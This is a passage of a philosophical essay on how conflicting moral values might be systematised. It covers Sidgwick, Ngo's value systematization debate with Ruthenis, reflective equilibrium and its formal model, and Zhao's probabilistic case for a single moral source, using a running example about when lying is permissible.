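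Hurka also thinks that Sidgwick often moved from the fact that common sense gives some weight to consequences to the claim that it gives weight to nothing else. Sidgwick called the duty to compensate people we have harmed a "simple deduction" from benevolence. Suppose Nora breaks her neighbour's window and has 200 to spend, and a stranger would gain as much from the money as the neighbour would. Judged by this gain alone, it doesn't matter which of them gets it, but most people think she owes it to the neighbour. A utilitarian can reply that a practice of paying for damage makes people more careful. That may well be true, and it would explain why the practice is useful, but it doesn't show that people who believe in the debt are thinking about usefulness.

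Sidgwick's own first principle is open to the objection he raised against the rules of common sense. Nearly everyone agrees that we should promote other people's good if nothing else is at stake. That principle is too weak to yield utilitarianism, because promises and debts might also be at stake. Removing the qualification makes it strong enough, but many people reject the unqualified principle, so it fails the condition of general agreement. Hurka concludes that Sidgwick allowed his axioms an ambiguity he had refused to allow those rules.

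There is also some dispute about how much Sidgwick relied on the fit with common sense. Rawls read him as relying on it entirely, according to *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology* (Skelton, 2010). But Sidgwick claimed to see, as clearly as any axiom of arithmetic, that it is right and reasonable to do what he believed would most promote universal good or happiness. If he was right, Hurka's doubts about common sense matter less to Sidgwick's conclusion, though other people would still have to see the same axiom.

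### Prudence and benevolence

According to Skorupski's *Three Methods and a Dualism*, Sidgwick distinguished three methods of ethics: following moral intuitions, pursuing one's own good, and pursuing everyone's good impartially. He held that practical reason supports only the last two. He thought the intuitive rules could be derived from utility, but he could find no deeper principle from which to derive both utility and self-interest.

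If an egoist claims that her own happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, Sidgwick can reply that equal happiness in anyone else must be equally good. But an egoist who says only that she ought to aim at her own happiness gives him "no opening", because he can't prove that the difference between her happiness and another person's is unimportant to her.

At best, he could show her that doing her duty was in her own interest. In a tolerable society it mostly is, since neglecting one's duties brings legal punishment, other people's disapproval and a guilty conscience. Sidgwick concluded that nobody can show by experience that duty and self-interest always coincide, and that this becomes harder to believe the more carefully one examines these penalties. A God who rewarded every dutiful act would make the two coincide, but Sidgwick looked for an intuition that such a God exists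 and found only the wish that virtue should be rewarded.

Even a divine reward wouldn't have given him a deeper value. It would have made the two values favour the same acts, but neither would have followed from the other.

Sidgwick thought we would have to give up "the idea of rationalising [morality] completely", but he didn't advise anyone to give up morality itself. He expected people to still do their duty in ordinary cases, where duty and interest agree. In the rarer cases where they conflict, reason would be "divided against itself" and couldn't settle the choice, so people would act on the stronger feeling. He had put this far more bleakly in 1874. *The sanctions of utilitarianism*, a paper on the final chapter of his first edition, quotes his verdict that "the Cosmos of Duty is thus really reduced to a Chaos".

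Sidgwick's two results have a common explanation. His method depended on showing that a rule leaves some cases unsettled, because it is vague or has unexplained exceptions, and that utility settles them. Common-sense duties often leave cases unsettled, but prudence and benevolence hardly ever do, because each ranks every option by a single quantity, however hard that quantity is to estimate. A deeper value could therefore only overrule them, and someone who holds one of them has no evident reason to accept that.

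### Ngo's value systematization

Ngo described a similar process in general terms in 2023. He was interested in how AI systems might come to have simple and far-reaching goals, but he started with people. He defined value systematization as the process of an agent coming to see its existing values as special cases of simpler ones that apply more widely. The definition covers any such change, whether or not it is correct.

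Ngo modelled this process on what happens to beliefs. Physicists came to see Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and biologists came to see most animal behaviour as examples of traits that help genes to spread. People choosing a theory balance simplicity against fit with the data. Ngo thinks people revising their values balance simplicity against conservatism, his term for preserving the values and goals they already have.

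In physics, too, deriving laws from a deeper theory can require changing them. Newton's theory and Einstein's disagree slightly about the orbit of Mercury, so relativity can't entail Newton's laws exactly as he stated them. It entails that they are very nearly right for slow bodies in weak gravity. Newton's laws survive in a restricted form, as H and K do under the want-to-know value.

Ngo's clearest example for values is utilitarianism, which he compares to relativity because it gives clear answers where earlier views were ill-defined. He adds that utilitarians must accept many conclusions that conflict with ordinary moral judgements, so the view appeals mostly to people who care much more about simplicity than about conservatism. One reader thought the comparison too generous and likened utilitarianism instead to the theory that the universe is an endless jumble of random stuff, which is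 simpler than our best physics but implies that we should expect to dissolve into chaos at any moment.

Other examples in *Value systematization* involve giving up less. Someone who cares about herself and the people around her may come to care about a far wider circle. Someone who dislikes oil spills, felled forests and dirty rivers may become an environmentalist. But Ngo notes that we rarely feel an urge to systematise our taste in food, and the urge may not be universal even in morality. One reply to the essay suggests that systematising morality is a habit of educated Westerners. It quotes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who told people stories about acts that were disgusting but harmed nobody. Students at the University of Pennsylvania readily explained their verdicts, and 73 per cent tolerated the act in even the most repellent story because nobody was hurt. A few blocks away, working-class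 adults who condemned the acts often stared at him when he asked why.

Ngo also describes the opposite process, which he calls value concretization, in which an agent's values become more specific. A person who starts out wanting to do good in general may end up caring mainly about one cause, and a person who values friendship may end up valuing a few particular friends. In his AI example, a system learns to value acquiring resources, and its developers then train it in an environment where money is the only resource. Valuing money would then earn as much reward as valuing resources in general. If money is also the simpler idea, the system may lose the broader value.

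A preference for simplicity doesn't always favour a deeper value. Nora could make her values simpler by generalising, but also by caring only about honesty towards Paul. Conservatism rules out the second option because she would lose nearly all her existing verdicts.

### Why give up X, Y and Z for W?

Thane Ruthenis, who proposed deleting values that never change the outcome, doubted that an agent would ever have a reason to generalise. His argument, in a comment on Ngo's essay, has four steps.

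1. An agent cares about X, Y and Z for their own sake.
2. W is a simple value that generates X, Y and Z.
3. The agent cares about X, Y and Z and doesn't care about W, so the fact that W generates them gives it no reason to start caring about W for its own sake.
4. So it will at most use W as a shortcut, and will check from time to time that W still serves X, Y and Z.

The agent would switch only if it also had a drive towards simpler values that outweighed X, Y and Z combined. Ruthenis asks why it would have such a drive.

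He also explains why people seem to generalise. We think about the world at several levels, from individual people up to whole economies, and we translate our values from one level to another to save effort. Suppose Hana is a finance minister who cares only about whether her friends Alice and Bob have jobs, and counts 1 for each friend in work. In a boom, Alice has a 90 per cent chance of a job and Bob 80 per cent, for an expected score of 1.7. In a recession the chances are 60 and 50 per cent, for a score of 1.1. A boom is therefore worth 0.6 more to her than a recession, so she works hard for general prosperity. If Alice and Bob then get jobs for life, a boom is worth no more to her than a recession. Ruthenis thinks an ideal agent would then stop working for prosperity, while a human might have forgotten why she cared about it.

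Ngo challenges the first step by denying that X, Y and Z are definite enough for the agent simply to go on caring about them. Before an agent systematises, it may have no way to decide what to do when two of its rules conflict, or what counts as lying. He compares this with biology before Darwin, when people had noticed that organisms suit their surroundings but their idea of fitness was mixed up with theology. Darwin's theory showed them that the old idea had been too unclear to keep. Ngo says an agent can keep its old values, but they will "make less sense" and leave many cases undecided. If it simplifies them instead, they may change a lot. He expects highly capable minds to notice and correct the parts of their own thinking that don't make sense.

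Ruthenis replied that people with several moral rules hesitate when the rules clash, but then pick one. He would describe such a person as having two utility functions and maximising their sum, which nearly always favours one option. Ngo thought this misdescribed people who live by rules, since they reject maximising anything. The description also moves the vagueness into the weights, which nobody has fixed. Nora ran into this when she tried to find a weight for kindness. A small change in the weights can reverse the verdict in a close case, and clashes are often close.

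Ruthenis and Ngo also disagreed about whether a better understanding of the world can change a well-defined value. Ruthenis imagined someone who wants one gear in a large machine to turn once a minute. Learning what the whole machine is for can leave her picture of that gear as accurate as before, so he saw no reason for her to want anything different. Ngo suggested that she might realise she had cared about whichever gear drives the piston, and be happy to see this one replaced by a copy. Ruthenis would call that a discovery about what she had valued all along. He had earlier compared a similar case to learning that a bank account you thought was your friend's belongs to a stranger, which changes where you send the money but not what you value.

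Ruthenis seems right about values that are already definite. If the want-to-know value required changing ten of the 95 verdicts Nora had reached without any clash, its greater simplicity wouldn't show her that those ten had been mistakes. Sidgwick's egoist is in the same position, and Sidgwick admitted that he couldn't persuade her.

Ngo seems right about the five clashes. Honesty and kindness together don't settle what Nora should do in those cases, so she loses nothing by accepting an answer from elsewhere, provided she wants one at all. Another reader asked why she should want one, since people usually follow whichever value feels stronger at the time. That habit is harmless if her feelings follow a steady pattern, but it will leave her worse off if they run in a circle, like Marta's preferences among jobs.

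But unclear values give her a reason only to make them clearer. She could do that by ranking honesty first, or by specifying it as Richardson proposed, and neither would require a deeper value. To explain why agents would seek one anyway, Ngo claims that most of them strongly value simplicity. Ruthenis answers that this preference would have to be strong enough to overpower the values it simplifies, and that "the simplest values are no values". He accepts that such a preference exists but doubts that it is strong in people. Neither of them measures its strength, and their exchange leaves open whether Nora ought to prefer the simpler values.

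Another reader doubted that anyone switches values just by deciding to. On this view, a simple rule describes a person's values, and adopting a new rule doesn't change them. Someone who follows a rule that conflicts with their values will probably feel bad. If Nora adopts the want-to-know value, tells the bridegroom that he looks calm and still regrets the lie, that would be some evidence that she cares about honesty for its own sake.

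### Refining two values case by case

Kaj Sotala, another participant in the discussion, described a way to make values more definite without deriving them from a deeper one. A person whose rules conflict can follow her gut feeling about which fits the situation better, and that decision then changes how she understands both rules. He pictures each rule as a region in a space of possible situations, with each new decision slightly shifting the border.

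He compares this with learning chess, quoting the player Josh Waitzkin. A beginner first learns a fixed value for each piece. Later she learns that a rook works better with a bishop than with a knight, but that a queen may work better with a knight. Eventually she takes in hundreds of such patterns at a glance and could not write them down as rules. Another commenter objected that chess has a single deeper value, winning. Sotala answered that the learning works the same way whether the feedback comes from a lost game or from a person's own sense that she chose badly.

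Nora might do something like this with her four lies. Suppose she rates each one out of 10 for how much the person needs the truth and how much it would hurt. The bridegroom gets 1 for need and 3 for hurt, her friend's party 0 and 4, Dev 7 and 4, and Paul 9 and 8. In a new case she does whatever she did in the nearest old one. A cousin asks whether the business he wants to put his savings into is a good idea, which she rates 8 and 6. The nearest cases are Paul and Dev, so she tells him the truth. She has settled the new case without adding a principle or changing any of her old verdicts.

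Her method works less well for cases between the clusters. Another cousin asks whether his speech for a wedding is funny, and it isn't. She puts his need at 4 and the hurt at 3. The nearest case is the bridegroom, at a distance of 3, against about 3.2 for Dev, so she may lie. If the cousin is slightly more sensitive and the hurt is 4, the nearest case is Dev, at 3, against about 3.2 for the bridegroom, so she must tell the truth. It is hard to believe that a permissible lie becomes wrong because the truth would hurt more.

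The fault is due partly to a crude measure of distance and to having only four cases. Nora would probably notice it, tell the cousin whatever seemed right, and remember that verdict as a fifth case. On Sotala's account, her values could gradually become more definite this way without ever following from a single value. But she could explain her answer only by pointing to the bridegroom or to Dev, and the cousin might reasonably ask what he has in common with either of them.

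## Reflective equilibrium as a way to choose the repair

Nora needs a principle before she can tell her cousin what his speech has in common with her other cases. Moral philosophers usually look for a principle by proposing one, finding the judgements it contradicts, changing one or the other, and repeating this until principles and judgements agree. They call this agreement reflective equilibrium. Knight describes the search for it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and some advocates think it is the only defensible method.

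Nelson Goodman described the procedure for reasoning in general in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). We amend a rule of inference if it leads to a conclusion we can't accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. Goodman admitted that rules and inferences then justify each other, but he thought this circle was harmless. Rawls applied the idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named it reflective equilibrium. Daniels developed it further from 1979.

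### Which judgements Nora may start from

Rawls wanted people to start from considered judgements, which they make when they have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge well. Nora should be calm and reasonably well informed, with nothing to gain from her answer. Her verdict that she may praise Paul's novel wouldn't qualify if she reached it while he sat waiting for her reply. A considered judgement can also be general, such as "Honesty matters more than tact", if Nora really believes it. A principle, by contrast, is a proposed description of her moral outlook, and she can try one out without believing it.

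Rawls also set aside judgements that a person has little confidence in. Raz replied that low confidence makes a judgement likely to be rejected later but is no reason to exclude it at the start. Knight gives the example of someone on the far right who feels some attraction to equality and liberty but has no clear idea of what they require. If he has to leave out these hesitant judgements, he discards both values before comparing them with anything, and he can't discover a principle that would have supported them.

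Other critics think the method admits too many judgements. Brandt objected that a person's confidence in her beliefs doesn't make them credible, so a coherent set of them might still be fiction. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath pointed out that even the judgement that we must kill people at random could meet Rawls's conditions. Defenders answer that nobody can tell which judgements are unjustified until they have considered the relevant arguments, which the method requires them to do. Knight compares someone who believes in random killing to a scientist with an unshakeable commitment to creationism, who may follow the usual procedures and still reach unreasonable conclusions. The comparison seems fair, but in making it Knight concedes that someone can be in equilibrium and badly wrong.

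### Narrow and wide equilibrium

In a narrow reflective equilibrium, a person finds principles that match the judgements she began with and corrects only a few irregularities. Nora came close to one when she found that the want-to-know value matched her verdicts on four lies. In a wide reflective equilibrium, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from outside ethics, such as what psychologists know about how people take bad news. Any of her judgements may change. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider every principle and argument, and compared his own theory of justice with only a few familiar rivals.

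Philosophers disagree about whether her original judgements should have special standing. Elgin thinks they have a presumption in their favour, because otherwise a person could make her beliefs agree by ignoring whatever doesn't fit. Michael DePaul gives the original judgements no priority. On his view, someone may read Marx or Nietzsche, undergo a moral conversion, and end up with beliefs that have little connection with her old ones.

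People using the wide version may be tempted to count the same evidence twice. In Knight's example, someone is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and adopts a principle of justice that says so. He then claims further support for the principle from two background theories, that nobody should be badly off except through their own choice and that nobody is responsible for their choices. But he believes the second theory only because he was convinced that nobody should be very badly off, so the two theories add no support beyond that conviction.

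Daniels ruled out such arguments with an independence constraint, which requires background theories to rest at least partly on judgements other than the ones that support the principle. He wanted to distinguish a real moral principle from an accidental generalisation, much as scientists distinguish a law of nature from a pattern that happens to fit their observations. Nora might defend the want-to-know value by claiming that people run their lives better when they know what they want to know. This claim would give her principle further support if she learned it from a study of hospital patients, but not if she believes it only because of her verdicts on Paul and Dev. DePaul thought a person could weed out accidental generalisations just by considering enough cases, and Margaret Holmgren suggested that it may be best to both apply the constraint and consider many cases.

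### Three equilibria for Nora

Nora could reach an equilibrium through any of the three repairs. Suppose she reads Nietzsche and comes to believe that kindness is a weakness. She loses confidence in the forty judgements that rested on kindness alone, and the remaining judgements agree with a principle of honesty. She has reached equilibrium by discarding a value. If she instead narrows honesty to facts that people need for important and legitimate decisions, her principle agrees with her verdicts on the four lies. The want-to-know value, which generalises, also agrees with those verdicts.

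Elgin's version makes discarding kindness harder, because Nora would need a reason to override forty judgements, while DePaul's makes it easier. Neither version gives her a way to choose between the narrower rule and the deeper value when both fit what she believes. Fanselow's test of coherence doesn't either, because it has no formula.

### A formal model

Beisbart, Betz and Brun do give a formula in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021). Their model covers the narrow version. It starts with a fixed pool of sentences about some topic, together with their negations and the logical relations among them. An agent's commitments are the sentences she accepts. They can't include both a sentence and its negation, but they may be inconsistent in less obvious ways. Her theory is a consistent set of principles, which are also sentences from the pool. Its content is everything that follows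 from them.

Three measures, each at most 1, determine how good a combination of commitments and theory is.

- **Account (A)** measures how closely the commitments match the theory's content. The agent incurs a penalty of 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each implication of the theory that she hasn't accepted. If the penalties add up to D and the pool has N sentences, not counting negations, then A = 1 − (D/N)².
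- **Systematicity (S)** measures how much the theory implies with few principles. With p principles and a content of n sentences, S = 1 − ((p − 1)/n)².
- **Faithfulness (F)** measures how much survives of the commitments she started with. She incurs a penalty of 1 for each one she has dropped or now denies, and none for adding new ones. The formula is otherwise the same as for account.

The overall score, which Beisbart and colleagues call the achievement function, is a weighted sum:

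Z(C, T | C₀) = α_A · A(C, T) + α_S · S(T) + α_F · F(C | C₀)

Here C stands for her current commitments, T for her theory and C₀ for her initial commitments. The three weights add up to 1. In their examples, the weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

The agent chooses the theory that scores best given her commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory. She repeats these two steps until neither changes anything. Her score never falls because she always picks the best option available, and she must eventually stop because there are finitely many combinations of theory and commitments.

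### One run, step by step

Beisbart and colleagues work through a case with seven abstract sentences. The seven sentences below have the same logical relations. Two are principles. The first, the ban, is that lying is always wrong. The second, the want-to-know principle, is that Nora should tell the people she knows whatever they would want to know, and may lie to them about the rest. The other five are judgements that Nora holds at the start. One concerns her grandmother, whose brother died last week. Her grandmother has asked the family to keep bad news from her and now wants to know how her brother is.

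| Judgement | Ban on lying | Want-to-know principle |
|---|---|---|
| Lying on a tax return is wrong | Implies it | No bearing |
| Telling her grandmother that her brother is well is wrong | Implies it | Contradicts it |
| Telling Dev that nobody noticed is wrong | Implies it | Implies it |
| Inventing an errand to get a friend to her party is all right | Contradicts it | Implies it |
| Nora should tell Ines, who would want to know, about her father's debts | No bearing | Implies it |

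The five judgements are consistent with one another, but neither principle fits them all.

1. Nora looks for a theory. The want-to-know principle alone misses the tax judgement and contradicts the one about her grandmother, for a penalty of 2. She hasn't yet accepted the principle or rejected the ban, which adds 0.6. Account is therefore 1 − (2.6/7)² = 0.862, and Z is 0.952. If she makes the tax judgement a second principle, account rises to 0.948 and systematicity falls from 1 to 0.980. Z is then 0.970, so she adopts both principles.
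2. She revises her commitments to match. She accepts the want-to-know principle, rejects the ban, and decides that she may lie to her grandmother after all. Z rises to 0.987.
3. She reconsiders her theory. Her commitments now match it perfectly, and because the formula squares the penalties, a single misfit costs little. She removes the tax judgement from her principles and gains more in systematicity than she loses in account. Z is 0.991.
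4. The tax judgement no longer follows from her theory, so she stops holding it. Z is 0.992, and nothing changes after that.

Nora now has a single principle that implies everything else she believes, but no view about lying on her tax return. She gave up a sound judgement because the weights make systematicity count more than five times as much as faithfulness. She also changed her mind about her grandmother without learning anything new about her.

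### What the weights decide

Other weights lead to other repairs. The table shows where the same procedure takes Nora from the same five judgements.

| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Final theory | Tax judgement | Grandmother judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | Want-to-know | Dropped | Reversed |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Want-to-know, plus the tax judgement | Kept | Reversed |
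| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Want-to-know, plus the tax judgement | Kept | Kept, though the theory contradicts it |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | Her five judgements, as a list | Kept | Kept |

When systematicity counts for less, she keeps the tax judgement and enlarges her theory to include it. When faithfulness counts for more than account, she also keeps the judgement about her grandmother, so she believes both a principle and something that contradicts it. When systematicity counts for almost nothing, she doesn't generalise at all.

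Ngo's account of how people revise their values has only two of these three considerations, simplicity and conservatism, which correspond roughly to systematicity and faithfulness. The model makes it clear how much depends on the balance between them. Beisbart and colleagues mention several ways to set it. One particular set of weights might be part of what reflective equilibrium means, the weights might depend on the topic, or each person might choose her own. They don't decide among these. If Nora may choose her own, she has exchanged the question of how to weigh honesty against kindness for the question of how to weigh a simple theory against her existing judgements. (Whether simplicity deserves any weight is a further question.)

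The model also measures simplicity crudely. Any theory with one principle gets the full score of 1 for systematicity, whether it implies fifty judgements or only itself. If the pool contained a sentence joining the want-to-know principle to the tax judgement, Nora could adopt it as her one principle and keep both with a full score, which is the honkindness trick again. Beisbart and colleagues reply that one can leave complicated sentences out of the pool. That works, but whoever assembles the pool then decides in advance which principles are simple.

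### What the simulations found

The model lets philosophers test claims about reflective equilibrium that they had previously only argued about. Beisbart and colleagues ran it from 500 random starting points, using the same seven sentences and weights. In 95 per cent of runs it stopped at a global optimum, the highest score any combination could reach. Three-quarters of those were full equilibria, in which the theory implies all the agent's commitments and nothing else. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88 and 65 per cent.

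Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the model on a much larger scale. They compared the original with three variants. One used a linear function in place of the squares in the formulas, for which they saw no stated reason. Another let the agent change her attitude to only one sentence at a time, and the third made both changes. For each of four pools of six to nine sentences plus their negations, they generated 50 sets of logical relations and 20 sets of starting commitments. With 36 combinations of weights and four versions of the model, this made 576,000 set-ups.

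The original model did less well here. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* reports that 76 per cent of the model's end points were global optima, and that the model could reach only 49 per cent of the global optima that existed. When the agent could change only one sentence at a time, with the formulas otherwise the same, just 33 per cent of the end points were global optima. This is discouraging because people mostly revise their beliefs a little at a time. Nora could reach a point where no small change would help, although a larger one would.

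The simulations also bear on Brandt's complaint that the method is too conservative because someone who starts with bad judgements ends with them. About 45 per cent of the starting sets were inconsistent. The chapter *Consistency* reports that the original model removed the inconsistency in about 46 per cent of the end points reached from these sets. Only 4 per cent of the end points reached from consistent sets were inconsistent, as Nora's is in the third row of her table.

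In the variants with straight lines, the agent always removed an initial inconsistency if account had more weight than faithfulness, and never did if faithfulness had more weight. So Brandt's complaint is correct for some weights and mistaken for others. Someone who wants the method to resolve contradictions has a reason to give account more weight than faithfulness, but this still leaves a wide range of weights to choose from.

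All these results come from small, randomly generated problems. Tanja Rechnitzer's reconstruction of a well-known article on the trolley problem needed 25 sentences. An agent who considered every possible set of commitments about those sentences would have to compare roughly 850 billion sets at each step. Freivogel and Cacean warn against extending their findings to cases of that size.

### When there is more than one equilibrium

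At the first step of Nora's run, the theory she adopted tied on score with another, which combined the ban on lying with the judgement about Ines. The program settles such ties at random. If it had chosen the other theory, she would have ended with the ban alone, condemned the party lie, and had no view about what to tell Ines. The same judgements and weights could therefore have led her to either of two opposed principles.

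Rawls accepted that one person may have several equilibria and that the course of her reflection can affect which she reaches. He left the matter there, since he described the search for equilibrium as "a kind of psychology" that doesn't presuppose objective moral truths. Others have said the method can justify a belief without showing it to be true, so two incompatible beliefs could both be justified. That may be right, but someone deciding whether to lie to her grandmother can't act on both beliefs.

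T. M. Scanlon suggests, more practically, that people whose equilibria differ should look for the point at which they diverged and ask who made the better decision there. That point might be a starting judgement, a later adjustment, or a principle that only one of them considered. If Nora did this with her two possible equilibria, she would trace the difference to a random choice and learn that nothing had favoured the want-to-know principle over the ban. She would then have a reason to look for more cases before adopting either. One judgement can be enough to break the tie, as Beisbart and colleagues show by reversing one of the five. If Nora had thought the party lie wrong, she would have ended with the ban.

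Agreement between people is harder still. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated a community whose members each search for an equilibrium. They built the model so that every member would find one, but the community seldom settled on a small number of equilibria, even under various constraints on how members deliberate. Members could fail to agree even when they all started in the same place, because they reconciled principles and cases differently. One person might add an exception to a principle where another would give up the judgement.

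Rawls later hoped that people with different moral outlooks could at least agree on political principles, each for their own reasons. Other philosophers consult the public while developing their theories. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and people who provide services to them, and revised their theory of disadvantage in response. Alice Baderin proposes that philosophers use the public's judgements about cases but not its theories, since many people have no general theory to offer. These approaches give philosophers a better range of starting judgements, but Baumgaertner and Lassiter's result suggests that a shared starting point won't be enough to produce agreement.

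### Order effects and emptiness

Considered judgements can also depend on things that everyone agrees are irrelevant. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015) gave professional philosophers versions of the trolley problem in different orders. They also asked them to choose between responses to an epidemic, with the outcomes described as either lives saved or lives lost. The order and wording affected the philosophers' answers at least as much as those of other academics. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these issues, or among those whom the experimenters made wait and encouraged to think about other ways of describing the case.

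Knight replies that someone seeking a wide equilibrium can include this research among her background theories and correct for the bias. The same goes for Singer's argument that evolution distorts our reactions to the footbridge case. But knowing that order affects judgements in general doesn't tell Nora which of her own judgements it has affected. She may have been too lenient about lying to her grandmother if she had just thought about the surprise party, or too severe if she had just thought about Dev. Reflection alone is unlikely to be enough, since it didn't help the philosophers, but she could ask several friends to consider the cases in different orders and rely only on the verdicts that stay the same.

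Replies like Knight's have led critics to suspect that the method is empty, because its defenders accept each fault that someone identifies and treat it as one more consideration to weigh. Singer called the wide version "close to vacuous", and Raz said it just returns us to ordinary philosophical argument. Scanlon thinks the charge is largely correct but less damaging than it sounds. A person using the method still may not treat any class of judgements as justified in advance, or leave out any class of considered judgements. The method therefore conflicts with Brandt's and Hare's methods for justifying moral views, and with attempts to derive morality from facts or from the meanings of words.

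Scanlon's reply shows that the method has some content, but the critics are right that it contributes little to the choice of a repair. Nora can't declare her judgements about kindness worthless before she begins, but her choice otherwise depends on which arguments she finds persuasive and how much importance she gives to simplicity.

### Whether Nora needs a principle at all

Rawls and Daniels both define equilibrium as agreement between judgements and principles. So someone who has considered and rejected every proposed principle can't be in equilibrium, however well her judgements fit together. This is odd, because the method lets her revise everything else. The index to Rawls's *Political Liberalism* gives a looser definition, on which a person is in equilibrium when her judgements "at all levels of generality are in line". On that definition, a utilitarian might be in equilibrium with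 one very general judgement, and Nora with several dozen particular ones.

François Schroeter described a way of reflecting that suits people who distrust moral theory. He modelled it on Socrates, who helped his pupils turn vague hunches into explicit beliefs. They could then endorse a belief, or find that it conflicted with another and revise one of them. A person can do this without aiming for a theory or expecting to finish. Nora does something similar when she compares a new case with the nearest old one, although she had trouble with her cousin's speech when a small change made a different old case the nearest.

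Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe a related practice called moral consistency reasoning, which begins when someone judges two similar cases differently. Suppose Nora's brother Felix gets their mother to her anniversary dinner by telling her that a pipe has burst at his flat. Nora is angry with him. Felix reminds her that she invented an errand for her friend's party, and that their mother enjoyed the dinner. Unless Nora can find a morally relevant difference between the two lies, she should change her response to one of them. Campbell and Kumar apply this to feelings as well as beliefs, so admitting that Felix did nothing wrong isn't enough if she stays angry with him and untroubled by her own lie.

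Nora might answer that their mother spent an hour driving across town in a panic, whereas her friend was only inconvenienced. That is a good answer only if she would also condemn her own lie if it had frightened her friend. Each difference she relies on commits her to a view about other cases, so she gradually builds parts of a principle without stating one. If she can't find a difference, the comparison doesn't determine whether she should forgive Felix or blame herself.

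This way of reasoning requires only two cases and no theory, so people can use it in ordinary conversation. But it exposes a problem only when someone has treated similar cases differently. Nora's difficulty with Paul's novel arises within a single case, so she can't use this method until she finds a similar case she is more certain about.

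## Whether there is reason to expect one value behind many

When Nora followed Beisbart and colleagues' procedure, she gave up a sound judgement about her tax return because the procedure gave so much weight to systematicity. Giving it up makes sense only if simpler moral theories are more likely to be true, or if simplicity is worth having for some other reason.

Monists think that a single value or principle lies beneath all the others, and pluralists deny it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* uses "foundational pluralism" for the view that several values are basic and no one value subsumes the rest. A person could follow dozens of everyday rules and still be a monist if she thought they all came from one source. Similarly, Heathwood (2015) argues in *Monism and Pluralism about Value* that someone may list health, friendship and knowledge as things that make a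 life go well and remain a monist, provided she thinks the same feature makes each of them good, such as being rational to aim at.

### Counting the possible patterns

Michael Zhao (2024), in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, adapts an argument for simplicity from the philosophy of science. If two students hand in identical essays, they might have written the same words independently, but it is far more likely that they worked together. Hans Reichenbach and later Elliott Sober drew the general lesson that a match between events is evidence of a common cause, because a common cause makes the match much more probable than separate causes do. The inference fails if separate causes were vastly more plausible to begin with.

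Zhao applies this to moral facts. Injuring people is wrong, and so are breaking promises and failing to return a kindness. A separate duty may cover each kind of act, or all three may be wrong because of one feature, such as causing suffering. If there are n possible duties, each kind of act could have been wrong or permissible regardless of the others, so 2ⁿ patterns of moral fact are possible. If a single feature determines them all and there are m candidates for it, only m patterns are possible, so each has a much larger share of the probability than each of the 2ⁿ patterns would.

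Zhao doesn't put numbers on this, but an example with ten kinds of act and ten candidate features can. If the duties are separate and every pattern is equally likely, each pattern has a probability of 1 in 1,024. If one feature settles everything, each of the ten possible patterns has a probability of 1 in 10. Knowing for certain that the facts matched one of those ten would favor unity by about 102 to 1.

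Nora has only her judgements, and some may be mistaken. Suppose each has a 0.1 chance of error. If the duties are separate, any particular set of ten judgements still has a probability of 1 in 1,024, because each act was as likely to be wrong as permissible, and her verdict on it is equally open. If the duties have one source, she can take the feature that fits her judgements best. It had a 1 in 10 chance of being the right one. If it is, each judgement that agrees with it had a probability of 0.9, and each misfit, meaning a judgement that contradicts it, had a probability of 0.1. With k misfits, the odds in favour of unity are

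(1/10 × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ × 0.1ᵏ) ÷ (1/1,024).

| Misfits | Probability of her judgements if there is one source | If the duties are separate | Which the judgements favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0349 | 0.00098 | One source, by 36 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.0039 | 0.00098 | One source, by 4 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.00098 | Separate duties, by 2.3 to 1 |

The calculation leaves out the other nine features, which would add almost nothing as long as they fit her judgements no better than chance.

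Each misfit divides the odds of a unified theory by nine, so even a few count heavily against it. A theory that explains wrongness by suffering already has two misfits if Nora's ten kinds of act include breaking a promise to a dead friend and turning down a proposal of marriage. Breaking the promise seems wrong although nobody suffers, and turning down the proposal may cause great suffering without being wrong.

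### Priors, trust and the choice of candidates

These odds measure only what Nora's judgements add to what she already believed. If she had first thought separate duties ten times as likely as a single source, then with no misfits she would now favour a single source by 3.6 to 1, and with one misfit she would favour separate duties by 2.5 to 1.

Zhao thinks such differences explain a split among moral realists, who believe there are moral truths in a demanding sense of "truth". Naturalists take ethics to describe part of the natural world, where simple explanations often succeed, so they tend to expect a simple theory. Non-naturalists, who think moral facts lie outside nature, have no such expectation, and many reject unified theories altogether.

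Zhao expects a person's trust in her judgements to matter as well. Ross thought the basic duties were as self-evident as mathematical axioms, so he had little reason to drop one for the sake of simplicity. Michael Huemer suspects that bias and framing distort many moral intuitions, and he is willing to overturn a lot of them. The arithmetic supports Zhao's claim about Ross. With an error rate of 0.01, one misfit very slightly favours separate duties, and two misfits favour them by about 106 to 1.

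It is less favourable to Huemer. With an error rate of 0.3, Nora can overrule a judgement more easily, but her judgements are also weaker evidence that there is a pattern to explain. A perfect fit then favours a single source by only 2.9 to 1, and with two misfits the judgements still favour separate duties, by 1.9 to 1. Ten judgements with two misfits don't favour a single source at any error rate. Someone in Huemer's position needs either a prior preference for simplicity or more judgements. More judgements help because a unified theory is penalised only once for choosing one feature out of ten. With twenty kinds of act, four misfits and an error rate of 0.1, the judgements favour a single source by 1.9 to 1, although the proportion of misfits is the same as in the last row of the table.

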